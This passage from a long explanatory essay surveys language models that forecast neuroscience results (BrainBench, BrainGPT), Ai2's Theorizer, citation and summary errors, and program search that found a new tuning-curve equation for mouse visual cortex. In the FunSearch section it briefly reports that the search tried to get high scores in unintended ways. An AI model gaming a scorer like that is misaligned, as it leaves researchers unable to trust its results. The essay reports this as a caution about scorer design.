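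The correlation of 0.15 is probably somewhat too low. The experts gave 1,011 answers to the 200 items written by people, or about five per item, so each item's measured difficulty is noisy. If the true difficulty varied between items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this noise would shrink a real correlation of about 0.21 to 0.15. Even 0.21 is far below 0.75. The experts mostly weren't using the same information as the models, or weren't using it in the same way.

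### BrainGPT

If published neuroscience contains a lot that a general model hasn't learned, further training on it should help. The researchers tried this with Mistral-7B and called the result BrainGPT. They collected about 1.3 billion tokens of text, made up of 332,807 abstracts and 123,085 full articles published in 100 journals between 2002 and 2022.

They used a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices $A$ and $B$, so an input $x$ gives

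$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but $A$ and $B$ with an inner width of 256 have only 2.1 million between them. Across the whole model, the added weights came to about 8% of the original number.

The score rose from 83% to 86%, or six more correct answers on 200 pairs. A single score near 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so luck may account for part of the gain. The reported significance test doesn't rule this out, because it compared the model's perplexity on the real abstracts before and after the training. It showed that the model had become better at predicting neuroscience prose, which would happen whether or not the model had become better at distinguishing true results from false ones.

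For anyone hoping to find the cortical learning algorithm in the literature, this is a rather modest gain from training on two decades of journals. Mistral-7B may already have learned most of what was useful for this task, or training a model to predict the next token may extract only a limited amount from a collection of papers, however large. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

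### Small models trained only on neuroscience

In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) asked whether the score depends on reasoning ability that comes from broad training or just on statistical patterns in the neuroscience literature. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 design with 124 million weights, from random initial weights on only the 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience.

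With the standard tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, this worked poorly. The standard tokenizer breaks up many technical terms. When the researchers built a new one from the neuroscience papers, which kept more of the names of brain regions and chemicals whole, the little model scored 63%, practically the same as the experts. Starting from the ordinary GPT-2 and fine-tuning it on the same papers gave 63.5%. Both studies also tried other models:

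| Test-taker | Number of weights | BrainBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, neuroscience text only | 124 million | 63% |
| Human experts | | 63.4% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on neuroscience | 124 million | 63.5% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 70.5% |
| GPT-2 large, neuroscience text only | 774 million | 72% |
| Average of the 15 main models | 6.7 to 180 billion | 81.4% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 82.5% |
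| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 83% |
| BrainGPT | 7 billion, plus 8% | 86% |

GPT-2 of this size can barely keep a paragraph on topic, and no one would say it understands the brain, so its score is good evidence that statistical patterns in the text are enough to match the average expert on this test. Those patterns needn't be shallow, though. Like the larger models, the small ones did worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were combining information from across the abstract.

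The result doesn't explain how larger models get from 63% to above 80%. They may have learned more patterns of the same kind, or they may be doing something closer to reasoning. Luo, Sun and Love attribute the improvement to size combined with the quality and relevance of the training text. Phi-3's performance supports this explanation, because it did as well as much larger models after training on text that Microsoft had selected with unusual care.

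In the original paper, Luo and colleagues proposed letting a model reason step by step before choosing, to find out more. This should help if forecasting a result is a kind of deduction. They suspected it wouldn't, because they thought the forecasts draw on many noisy signals spread across the field. Developers have since built families of models around step-by-step reasoning, so somebody could now run the experiment properly.

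### Models trained on reversed text

In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on papers whose whole text had been reversed character by character, so that "decreases" became "sesaerced". They then tested the models on reversed BrainBench items. These models did about as well as those trained on normal text, and the largest beat the human experts. The researchers concluded that language models are general pattern learners and that their success with language is poor evidence that they process it as people do.

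They also reported that the backward models agreed even less with the experts about which items were hard, with a correlation of 0.05 against 0.13 for the forward models. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, pointed out that the earlier study had left out the marker for the start of a text and had used different tokenizers for the two directions, so the forward and backward perplexities didn't measure quite the same thing. With both faults corrected, the two directions again did equally well on BrainBench, and their correlations with the experts were 0.12 and 0.10, a difference that could easily be chance.

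The 2025 paper also includes a proof that bears on how to interpret all this. The probability of a two-word text is the same whichever word comes first in the calculation:

$$p(a)\,p(b \mid a) = p(b)\,p(a \mid b)$$

Luo, Xu and colleagues extend this to texts of any length and any fixed reading order. A model that had learned the true probabilities would assign an abstract the same probability backwards as forwards.

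A backward model processes an abstract's conclusion first, then the results and finally the methods, so it must be judging how well the parts fit together rather than predicting an outcome from the experiment's design. The forward models may well be doing the same, which counts against describing BrainBench as a test of foresight in the everyday sense. But the performance on reversed text doesn't show that the models lack understanding. By the same proof, a reader who understood neuroscience perfectly would also assign equal probabilities to a text in both directions.

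### Combining people and models

If models and experts make different mistakes, a team of both might beat either. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this on the 100 items written by GPT-4, with three conversational versions of Llama 2. They treated each member's choice as a number, positive for one abstract and negative for the other, and larger if the member was more confident. A logistic regression then worked out how much weight each member deserved. For one model and one person it looks like

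$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2)}}$$

In an invented example, the model mildly favours the first abstract ($x_1 = 0.3$) and has a weight of 2, while the person strongly favours the second ($x_2 = -0.9$) and has a weight of 1. The weighted sum is $-0.3$, which gives the first abstract about a 43% probability of being real, so the team picks the second, as the person did. The less reliable member can therefore decide the team's answer when it is confident and the other isn't.

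Adding a human improved every combination of models, but the improvement was no longer reliable when the researchers ignored confidence. So in 2024 the experts still had information that the models lacked, and could tell to some extent when they had it.

Yáñez and colleagues deliberately picked models and items for which the gap was fairly small, because human judgments can't improve the predictions of a model that is hardly ever wrong. The benefit of combining the two may well shrink as models improve. The method also doesn't show what the people knew. They could have understood the mechanisms, or just known which laboratories and techniques produce reliable results.

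### Newer models and harder questions

Nobody seems to have published BrainBench scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The 2025 study of reversed text used the test again, but only with GPT-2. Rerunning the test with the same 2023 abstracts would not mean much, because they are now old enough to be in the training data of any recent model. The scoring method also requires the probability of each token in a given text, which companies that sell access to their best models mostly don't provide.

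The closest recent test, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), covers other sciences. Its 405 questions are based on experiments in physics, biology and chemistry published after March 2025. *SciPredict* tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as well as human experts. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required a free description of the outcome or a number within an acceptable range.

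The models got between 14% and 26% right, and the experts about 20%. Both did far worse than on BrainBench, probably mostly because of the format. It is much easier to recognise the true result beside a false one than to come up with it. Experts scored 63.4% on BrainBench, and there is no reason to think that the experts in this study were so much worse at science. Accuracy also generally fell from multiple-choice questions to free descriptions, and again to numerical answers.

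Two other findings are more worrying for the literature proposal. The first is that the models' stated confidence in SciPredict didn't track their accuracy. When experts judged that an outcome was predictable without running the experiment, they were right about 80% of the time, and when they judged that it wasn't, about 5%. The models were right about 20% of the time, however confident they said they were. This doesn't necessarily contradict BrainBench, which read confidence from the model's internal probabilities, whereas SciPredict asked the model to state it. Luo and colleagues had warned that asking in words may give less reliable judgments, so a model may contain useful information about confidence that its answers don't express.

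Second, the models improved by about 3 points on average when experts picked out the relevant earlier findings and supplied them with the question. When the models had to supply their own background, they often did worse than with none, because they added irrelevant details or misleading assumptions. The literature proposal depends mainly on a language model's ability to choose which of a hundred thousand papers bear on a question. Sehwag and colleagues tested models from late 2025, and better ones have appeared since, so this weakness may already have lessened.

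How well LLMs predict experimental results also depends on the field. The evidence is more encouraging in social science, where Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that LLMs can predict the results of experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites their paper.

Forecasting whole advances is harder still. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes CUSP, a benchmark that tests models on scientific developments from after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 chose the right mechanism from a list 79.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. But when asked whether an advance would happen at all, it was right 49.1% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

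### Getting the direction right without a mechanism

Consider an abstract in which researchers block a certain receptor in the cortex of mice and then train the animals on a task. The real version reports that the mice learned more slowly, and the altered one that they learned faster. Suppose 80% of published studies that block something during learning report slower learning. A program that always chose "slower" would get 80% of such items right, about the average score of the models on BrainBench, without containing anything about receptors, mice or learning. (The 80% is invented, and real items vary far more than this.)

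A system that knows something about receptors might do better, but it still wouldn't need to know how the cortex learns, because nearly every theory of learning predicts that blocking a process the cortex needs will slow learning. In the dopamine rule from the previous section, a pulse of dopamine strengthens the synapse whether $\tau$ is short or long, so both versions predict the same direction of change. They differ only in how much the synapse changes, which a choice between "increases" and "decreases" doesn't test. *From Prediction to Understanding*, a 2025 paper on AI models of brain activity, raises the same doubt about whether models that predict recordings of neurons capture the process that generated the data or are just one of many possible fits.

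Good forecasts could still help in the search for the algorithm. Suppose a design depends on 20 open yes-or-no questions, as in the earlier case, and a model has an 81.4% chance of answering each correctly, independently of the others. Its best guess at the full design would be right with probability $0.814^{20}$, or about 1 in 61, compared with about one in a million for random guessing. With 50 questions, the model's chance would fall to about 1 in 29,000. If its confidence were calibrated, researchers could revise its best guess by changing the least certain answers first.

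This is much too generous. BrainBench items are questions that an experiment has already answered, usually in a way that fits with earlier work. Questions about the cortex remain open partly because the experiments disagree or nobody has been able to do them. The errors wouldn't be independent either. If neuroscientists share a mistaken assumption, a model trained on their papers will probably get every question that depends on it wrong, as Co-Scientist did with the plasmids. Luo and colleagues warn that scientists might drop a study because a model's prediction contradicts their own. In some of those cases the literature will be wrong, and the study would have been a breakthrough.

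Asking the model to explain its forecasts might reveal the mechanism. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help with prediction. The experiments were computational, such as changing a program that predicts whether a chemical is toxic and measuring how much its accuracy changed. A language model explained what a planned change should do, and a model then forecast the outcome with and without that explanation.

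In the toxicity experiments, the explanation reduced the difference between repeated forecasts by 64.5%. The average error barely changed, from 0.02056 to 0.02041, so the closer agreement did not mean that the forecasts were more reliable. As a control, the researchers wrote out a mechanism they knew to be correct for another set of cases, and this reduced the error by 2.6 percentage points. The forecasting model could therefore use a correct mechanism when given one, but the explanations that models wrote themselves brought no confirmed gain in accuracy.

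Luo and colleagues expect language models to overtake people at prediction, and they see a role for human experts in supplying the explanations that go with it. They write that "prediction is very important, but not everything", and they did not claim that BrainBench measures explanation.

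## Theorizer: writing theories from thousands of papers

The BrainBench researchers left explaining results to human experts. Theorizer is an attempt to automate part of that work. It reads up to a hundred papers on a topic and writes general laws about it, each with a scope and a list of supporting findings. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit in Seattle, released it in January 2026. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to write 2,856 theories from 13,744 papers. The paper appeared that July in the proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

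This is probably the closest existing test of whether a program can turn a body of literature into theory, but the papers were about artificial intelligence and language processing, not neuroscience. The researchers sampled 50 papers from recent AI conferences to get a spread of topics, and had a program write two requests for theories from each, one general and one specific. One request mentions the brain, but it is about how a machine-learning method finds connections between brain regions in noisy scans. Theorizer can also only use papers that are free to download. Most AI papers are, but the restriction would probably exclude a good part of neuroscience.

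### From a request to a theory

A user asks for a theory of how one thing affects another. Theorizer rewrites the request as a search query, finds relevant papers and downloads their full text. If it has fewer than 100 papers, it adds the most relevant ones from their references.

Next, the language model GPT-4.1 designs a form for each paper. For a request about tutoring programs, the form had fields for the subject taught, the students, the study design, the results and any evidence against the effect. A cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, reads each paper and fills in the form. This is a sensible way to fit a hundred papers into one prompt, but GPT-4.1 designs the form from the request, before any model has read the papers. An important fact with no field will probably get lost. In a study of synapses, that could be the age of the animal or the temperature of the tissue.

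GPT-4.1 then receives the completed forms together and writes the theories. If the forms are too long for its input, the program drops some of the evidence at random. Suppose three papers out of a hundred report that an effect disappears under some condition, and the program drops half of the forms. The chance that it drops all three is about one in eight, and that would leave GPT-4.1 with no evidence of the exception when it writes the theories.

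Finally, GPT-4.1 criticises and revises each theory to make it more consistent and specific and to attach the right evidence to each law. It also rates how new each law is. Jansen and colleagues left out the laws it rated as already known or close to it, which were 1% to 18% of the laws, depending on the settings. The process takes 15 to 30 minutes per request and costs about 26 cents per theory in model fees.

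### A law about simulated classmates

Each finished theory is a set of triples $\langle l, s, e \rangle$, where $l$ is a law, $s$ is the scope in which it should hold and $e$ is the evidence. Most theories contain one or two laws.

One of the theories concerns tutoring programs built on language models. Its law is that several simulated characters, such as a teacher, an assistant and some classmates, give students a stronger sense of company and make them more engaged and motivated than a single tutor does. Its scope is school and university teaching in which social learning matters. The benefit may be smaller in two special cases, tasks driven by assessment and students with social anxiety. Its evidence includes an experiment with a program called SimClass. When the developers removed the simulated classmates, students said 26.5% less in one course and 45.2% less in another.

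GPT-4.1 rated this law as new. In a later, more careful check, other models compared it with 54 of the papers it was based on and found that three or four of those papers had already reported the basic effect. The new parts were the proposed chain of causes and the claim that the effect holds across subjects and levels of education.

### Scoring the laws against later papers

GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024, but Theorizer could also draw on papers published up to June 2025. Jansen and colleagues reserved papers from July to December 2025 for the backtest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each law into about five specific predictions and wrote down what comparison a paper would have to report to test each one. A search tool then looked for recent papers that might be relevant, and Claude judged whether each paper supported the prediction, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. In total,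 Claude compared laws with papers 16,713 times, using 4,554 different papers.

If $a$ papers support a prediction and $b$ contradict it, the prediction's precision is

$$P = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

To calculate a law's precision, Theorizer takes the share of papers testing each prediction that support it, then averages these shares over the predictions that at least one paper tested. For example, suppose a law makes five predictions. Three papers support the first and one contradicts it, one paper supports the second, and no paper has tested the other three. The law's precision is $(0.75 + 1)/2$, or about 88%. Recall is the share of laws, or of predictions, that at least one paper tested.

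Jansen and colleagues compared theories based on papers with theories that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory. They also asked for theories with instructions that stressed either accuracy or novelty.

| | Accuracy, from memory | Accuracy, from papers | Novelty, from memory | Novelty, from papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 88% | 90% | 34% | 61% |
| Laws with at least one test | 45% | 51% | 4% | 16% |
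| Predictions with at least one test | 20% | 24% | 1% | 6% |
| Number of laws behind the precision figure | 515 | 467 | 34 | 121 |

The accuracy-focused theories did well with or without papers. But a score of 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because AI papers mostly report that a proposed method helps, and researchers often don't publish their failures. A law stating that some method helps will usually find support. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards positive results.

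For the novelty-focused theories, reading papers raised precision from 34% to 61%. If we treat each law as a single yes-or-no outcome, the standard errors are about 8 and 4 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (although laws written for the same request aren't really independent). The bigger limitation is that later papers tested only 6% of the predictions from paper-based theories in the six months. Very roughly, they supported 4% of all these predictions and contradicted 2%.

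The judging also looks lenient. For the law about simulated classmates, Claude found support for two of the five predictions, both from the same experiment. One prediction was that a greater variety of roles would increase engagement or the sense of company, and the rules required a paper to measure one of these. The experiment varied the number of characters and measured students' level of thinking. Claude counted it as support anyway, and the law got a perfect score. This is only one case, but Jansen and colleagues picked it as their worked example.

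GPT-4.1 also overestimated the chance that its more adventurous laws were true. On average, it put that chance at 67% for laws written from memory and 76% for laws written from papers. In its announcement, *Theorizer*, Ai2 recommends treating the system's output as a starting point.

### Why papers helped most with new ideas

GPT-4.1 has already learned the well-established regularities of AI research, so papers can't add much to a theory that sticks to them. Asking for novel theories pushes the model towards questions on which it has learned less, where the findings extracted from papers rule out some guesses that would otherwise look reasonable. Papers also add variety. When the researchers repeated the same request many times, the theories written from memory were soon almost all duplicates, while fewer of those written from papers were.

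Part of the gain may come simply from newer information, though, because the paper-based theories had information that was a year more recent. The second half of 2025 is easier to predict from what people knew that June than from what they knew in June 2024, even for a model that doesn't combine findings. Limiting Theorizer to papers from before June 2024 would have separated the benefit of reading from the benefit of newer information.

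The paper-based laws may also have been less original. They were four times as likely to concern something that another group tested within six months. In a check of 100 laws from each condition, the judging models judged that 77% of the paper-based laws framed the subject in a new way, compared with 99% of those written from memory. So some of the extra precision may have come from the laws being closer to what researchers were already doing.

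Even so, the result is somewhat encouraging for the literature proposal, because a cortical learning algorithm would be new and a model couldn't just recall it. The same backtest would be harder to run in neuroscience. An AI group can often test an idea in days or weeks, but an experiment on learning in live animals can take years, so researchers would probably test even fewer of the predictions within six months.

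### What a programmer would still have to supply

The law about simulated classmates gives a direction. If $x$ is the number of simulated roles and $y$ is the student's engagement, it amounts roughly to

$$\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} > 0 \quad \text{within the scope } s$$

A learning algorithm has to give the next state of the system exactly:

$$w_{t+1} = f(w_t, x_t, m_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for all the connection strengths at time $t$, $x_t$ for the activity of the neurons, and $m_t$ for other signals such as dopamine. The function $f$ must return a value for every combination of inputs, including those that no paper covers. Infinitely many functions satisfy any list of inequalities, and most of them would not produce useful learning. Theorizer can also write quantitative laws, but a formula for one relationship doesn't give a procedure for the whole system.

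Building a tutoring program from the law would require writing the code that decides which character speaks next, what each one remembers and when the lesson ends. The law covers all of this with the phrase "dynamic conversational orchestration". That is enough for its purpose, because SimClass already had such code and the law only summarises how programs like it affect students.

Much of Theorizer's corpus is like this, since AI researchers mostly study things they or their colleagues built. In neuroscience nobody has the code, and recovering it is the goal of the literature proposal. A hundred well-supported laws about when synapses change would still be useful, because researchers could reject candidate algorithms that break them.

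Asking for equations instead of sentences makes laws more precise but not necessarily correct. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a benchmark of 118 problems from six disciplines, found that a formula can predict unseen data well without being scientifically valid.

### Invented references and unsupported claims

Theorizer's laws depend on the forms that GPT-5 mini fills in, so it matters how reliably language models read papers. Their best-known failure is citing papers that don't exist. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without a search tool. They found a matching publication for 78.3% of the references at low reasoning effort and 84.8% at high effort.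 Some of the rest may be real publications that the databases they searched lack or that the model described wrongly.

Search tools help, but they don't remove the problem by themselves. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten models and agents, none newer than 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses each system cited had probably never existed. "Deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search.

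Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that checks whether a web address works and let three models use it to correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged.

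A working link can still lead to a paper that doesn't support the claim. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads about 1,500 papers per run and also analyses data. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports without seeing the system's own sources. They confirmed 82.1% of the statements that came from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the literature and the data together. The percentages imply that the second figure represents 11 statements out of 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, the system was probably worse at combining findings than at reporting them, and the literature proposal requires a lot of combining.

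### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can cite the right paper and still overstate how widely its result applies. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a summary as too general if it left out that a result applied only to a particular group, changed a past-tense result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

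For example, one trial found that a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo at two particular doses over 26 weeks, but didn't affect body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B summarised the drug as effective and safe for young people with the disease. That model, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The Claude models did so far less often, and their summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries written by human experts. The odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

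Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made things worse, roughly doubling the odds. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds by 76%. The measure is strict because it counts changes of tense, which are often harmless. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates could be quite different now, though among these ten the newer models mostly did worse than the older ones.

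This kind of error would be especially harmful in a search for the cortical learning algorithm. "Synapses in slices of young rat cortex strengthened after sixty pairings" easily becomes "synapses strengthen when neurons fire together", and the lost details often distinguish one plasticity rule from another. Theorizer's separate entry for scope is a reasonable precaution, provided that the restriction was recorded on the form.

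### Contradictions that depend on what is comparable

A reader of a large literature also has to notice when findings conflict. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested whether models could do this within single papers on microbes and cancer, in which human readers had found 13 contradictions. Given the full papers, only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any, and they found just one. When the researchers isolated the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12 and Gemini found 11.

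Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, studied conflicts between laboratories with two recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The laboratory reports were synthetic, so there was a best answer to check against. In the basic puzzle, laboratories A, B and C repeat some of each other's experiments, but a copying accident may have reversed every increase and decrease in some of their records. Let $x_A$ be 1 if A's records are reversed and 0 if they aren't, and likewise for B and C. If A and B agree on a shared experiment, either both records are reversed or neither is. Suppose B and C also agree on one, but A and C disagree:

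$$x_A \oplus x_B = 0, \qquad x_B \oplus x_C = 0, \qquad x_A \oplus x_C = 1$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 0 if the two values are the same and 1 if they differ. The first two equations imply that A and C are the same, which contradicts the third, so the goal is to satisfy as many equations as possible. The actual test had 48 cases, each with twelve laboratories and 24 constraints. The best answer satisfied 23 constraints, and only one other answer satisfied 22.

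When the researchers stated the constraints directly, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best answer in 90% of cases and Opus 5 in 96%. They then wrote the same constraints as laboratory reports, arranged so that a rival answer agreed better with textbook biology. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 65% and Opus 5's to 27%, with Opus 5 choosing the rival answer in 71% of cases. When the researchers rearranged the reports to remove the biological preference, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77% and Opus 5 scored 79%.

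A sensible scientist might also prefer the textbook answer. It broke one more constraint, but it agreed with expected biology on 15 to 21 more of the 44 reports. Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the constraints is better science. But preferring the textbook answer is a bad habit if the textbook is wrong, and dozens of competing theories of the cortex can't all be right.

When asked to put the evidence into formal terms first, Opus 5 found the best answer in 44% of cases. Telling it in one more sentence that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment, but not which reports belonged together, raised this to 92%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88% without the sentence and 85% with it. Neuroscientists can't always supply such a sentence, because they often disagree about whether two measurements of synaptic change are comparable.

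## An equation for visual neurons found by program search

A system that works from papers is limited by how well they describe what happened in the laboratory, whereas program search starts from the measurements. In November 2025, Kenneth Harris's laboratory at University College London reported using program search to find a new equation for how neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to moving stripes. The search took 45 minutes and cost $8.25, and the equation also accounted for a property of the recordings that the search had not been set up to explain.

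### From cap sets to equations

The best-known early version of the method is FunSearch, from Google DeepMind. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) applied it to problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a computer to evaluate. One was the cap set problem, where the goal is to pick as many points as possible from a grid with many dimensions without any three lying on a line. The language model wrote a short function that decided which points to add first, a fixed program used the function to build a set and scored the result, and functions that scored well went into later prompts. FunSearch found solutions that mathematicians hadn't known.

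It did so without much knowledge of mathematics. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the models "definitely did not have any advanced knowledge about the problem domain". He credits hill climbing, keeping each small improvement and building on it. The researchers also helped by noticing symmetries in some of the high-scoring programs and restricting the search to symmetric solutions. Novikov also saw attempts during the search to get high scores in unintended ways, so the scorer needs at least as much care as the prompt.

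This complicates the literature proposal. If program search can succeed with almost no background knowledge, a success on brain data isn't by itself evidence that the model's reading of neuroscience helped.

Searching for an equation adds a step, because an equation contains numbers as well as a form. In the procedure that *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the language model writes a template with the numbers left blank, and an ordinary optimisation routine fills them in. If $r_i$ is the measured response to stimulus $\theta_i$ and $a$ stands for the adjustable numbers, the template $f$ gets the score

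$$S(f) = -\min_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r_i - f(\theta_i; a)\bigr)^2$$

so a perfect fit scores zero and everything else scores less. The system discards programs that crash or give unstable results. It keeps the good ones in several separate pools, so that the search doesn't settle too early on variants of one idea.

### Two descriptions of the same neurons

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1, respond best to stripes at a particular angle. A graph of a neuron's response against the angle is its tuning curve. *Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound on Estimates of Memory Variability* uses a standard equation for it:

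$$r(\theta) = \alpha + \beta\, e^{\kappa(\cos(\theta-\varphi)-1)}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the neuron's preferred angle, $\alpha$ its baseline activity, $\beta$ the height of the peak and $\kappa$ its narrowness. Close to the peak, the curve is almost exactly a Gaussian (a bell curve). Many neurons also respond when the same stripes drift the opposite way, so the usual curve for moving stripes has two bumps (a "double Gaussian").

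Researchers can also analyze all the neurons together. If they record 10,000 neurons, each stimulus produces a list of 10,000 numbers, which is a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these points vary most, then the direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. If the first few directions account for nearly all the variation, the code is low-dimensional.

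For these stimuli, which differ only in one angle, the standard tuning curve implies that the variance falls exponentially from one direction to the next, so a few directions are enough. But in recordings from mouse V1, the variance along the $n$th direction falls only as a power of $n$, with an exponent of about 4, according to Harris (2025), which leaves measurable variance in many more directions. Since the same neurons produce both the tuning curves and the population code, the standard equation had to be wrong somewhere.

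Fourier analysis, which breaks a curve into waves of different frequencies, connects the two descriptions. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* points out that neurons in many brain areas have tuning curves of similar shape that differ in properties such as preferred stimulus and width. In the simplest case, the curves are identical except for their preferred angles, which are evenly spaced around the circle. The principal directions then correspond to sine and cosine waves, and the variance at each frequency is proportional to the squared strength of that frequency in a single neuron's curve. One neuron's tuning curve therefore determines the whole population spectrum in this idealised case.

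### Forty-five minutes of trial and error

*How to collaborate with AI*, an account by Harris's laboratory in The Transmitter, describes how the researchers turned this problem into a game for a language model. The model had to write Python programs that predicted a neuron's response to a visual stimulus, given numbers describing that neuron's tuning. A fixed pipeline scored how well each program fitted the recordings.

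Each new prompt contained the code and scores of earlier attempts, along with plots showing where their predictions differed from the actual tuning curves. The model could read the plots as images, and according to Harris, comments in the programs it wrote described how it had used them. A plot is more informative than a score because it can show how the fit is poor, for example that a curve is too flat at the top.

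The system tried a few hundred candidates. If there were 300, each took about nine seconds and cost less than three cents. The winning equation added a few features to the double Gaussian. The most important was to replace the exponent 2 in the Gaussian with a number that could vary from neuron to neuron. Leaving out the baseline, the second bump and the other details, the new curve is

$$f(\theta) = e^{-(|\theta|/\sigma)^p}$$

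where $\theta$ is now the distance from the preferred angle, $\sigma$ sets the width and $p$ sets the shape of the peak. At $p = 2$ this is the ordinary Gaussian. At $p = 1$ the two sides meet in a corner, and below 1 they form a spike. Between 1 and 2 the top looks rounded, but its curvature at the very tip is infinite.

The new curve fitted single neurons only modestly better, because it improved the fit only near the peak. Most neurons had a $p$ of about 1. An experimenter who shows stripes every 30 degrees, say, will hardly ever sample the tip, so the feature would be easy to miss without finely spaced stimuli like those in these recordings.

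### Why a sharp peak changes the population code

The strength of frequency $\omega$ in the curve is its Fourier transform, $\hat f(\omega)$. For the Gaussian and the cornered curve it has an exact form, and squaring it gives the variance:

$$p = 2:\quad |\hat f(\omega)|^2 = \pi\sigma^2 e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2} \qquad\qquad p = 1:\quad |\hat f(\omega)|^2 = \frac{4\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2\omega^2)^2}$$

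The Gaussian's variance falls faster than any power of the frequency. At high frequencies the 1 in the other formula is negligible, so its variance falls as $1/\omega^4$. Each frequency has two directions, a sine and a cosine, so numbering the directions instead of the frequencies leaves the exponent at 4.

With a width of half a radian, about 29 degrees, the variance compared with that at frequency 1 (one full wave around the circle) is:

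| Frequency | Gaussian, $p = 2$ | Corner, $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.0000042 | 0.0023 |
| 20 | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0.00015 |

The curves are similar up to frequency 5, which helps explain why the Gaussian seemed good enough for so long. By frequency 20, the Gaussian has fallen almost to zero.

The same pattern holds for other values of $p$ below 2. Near the tip the curve looks like $1 - (|\theta|/\sigma)^p$, and the sharp term $|\theta|^p$ controls the high frequencies:

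$$\hat f(\omega) \approx \frac{2\,\Gamma(p+1)\,\sin(\pi p/2)}{\sigma^{p}\,\omega^{p+1}}$$

($\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers.) Squaring this gives an exponent of $2(p+1)$, the general result that Harris's group proved. The exponent is 5 for $p = 1.5$ and 4 for $p = 1$, in line with the recordings. At $p = 2$ the sine is zero, so the term disappears and only the much faster Gaussian decay remains.

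No finite set of measurements can establish that a peak is perfectly sharp. If the real curves were slightly rounded within a degree of the tip, the variance would follow the fourth power throughout the measured range and drop faster only beyond it. The equation is best treated as accurate down to the spacing of the stimuli.

The match with the population is still impressive, because the scorer used only the fits to single neurons, not population dimensionality. Tilbury and colleagues (2025) emphasise this in the laboratory's preprint, *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery*. A flexible equation could have improved the single-neuron fits by describing noise, but we would not expect such an equation to match the population exponent too. Tilbury and colleagues also found non-smooth peaks and the same kind of high-dimensional code in head-direction cells, which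 fire when an animal faces a particular way.

### What the people did

Harris's group chose the question, collected suitable data, designed the scorer, recognised that the winning equation solved their puzzle, and wrote the proof. The language model kept generating better equations.

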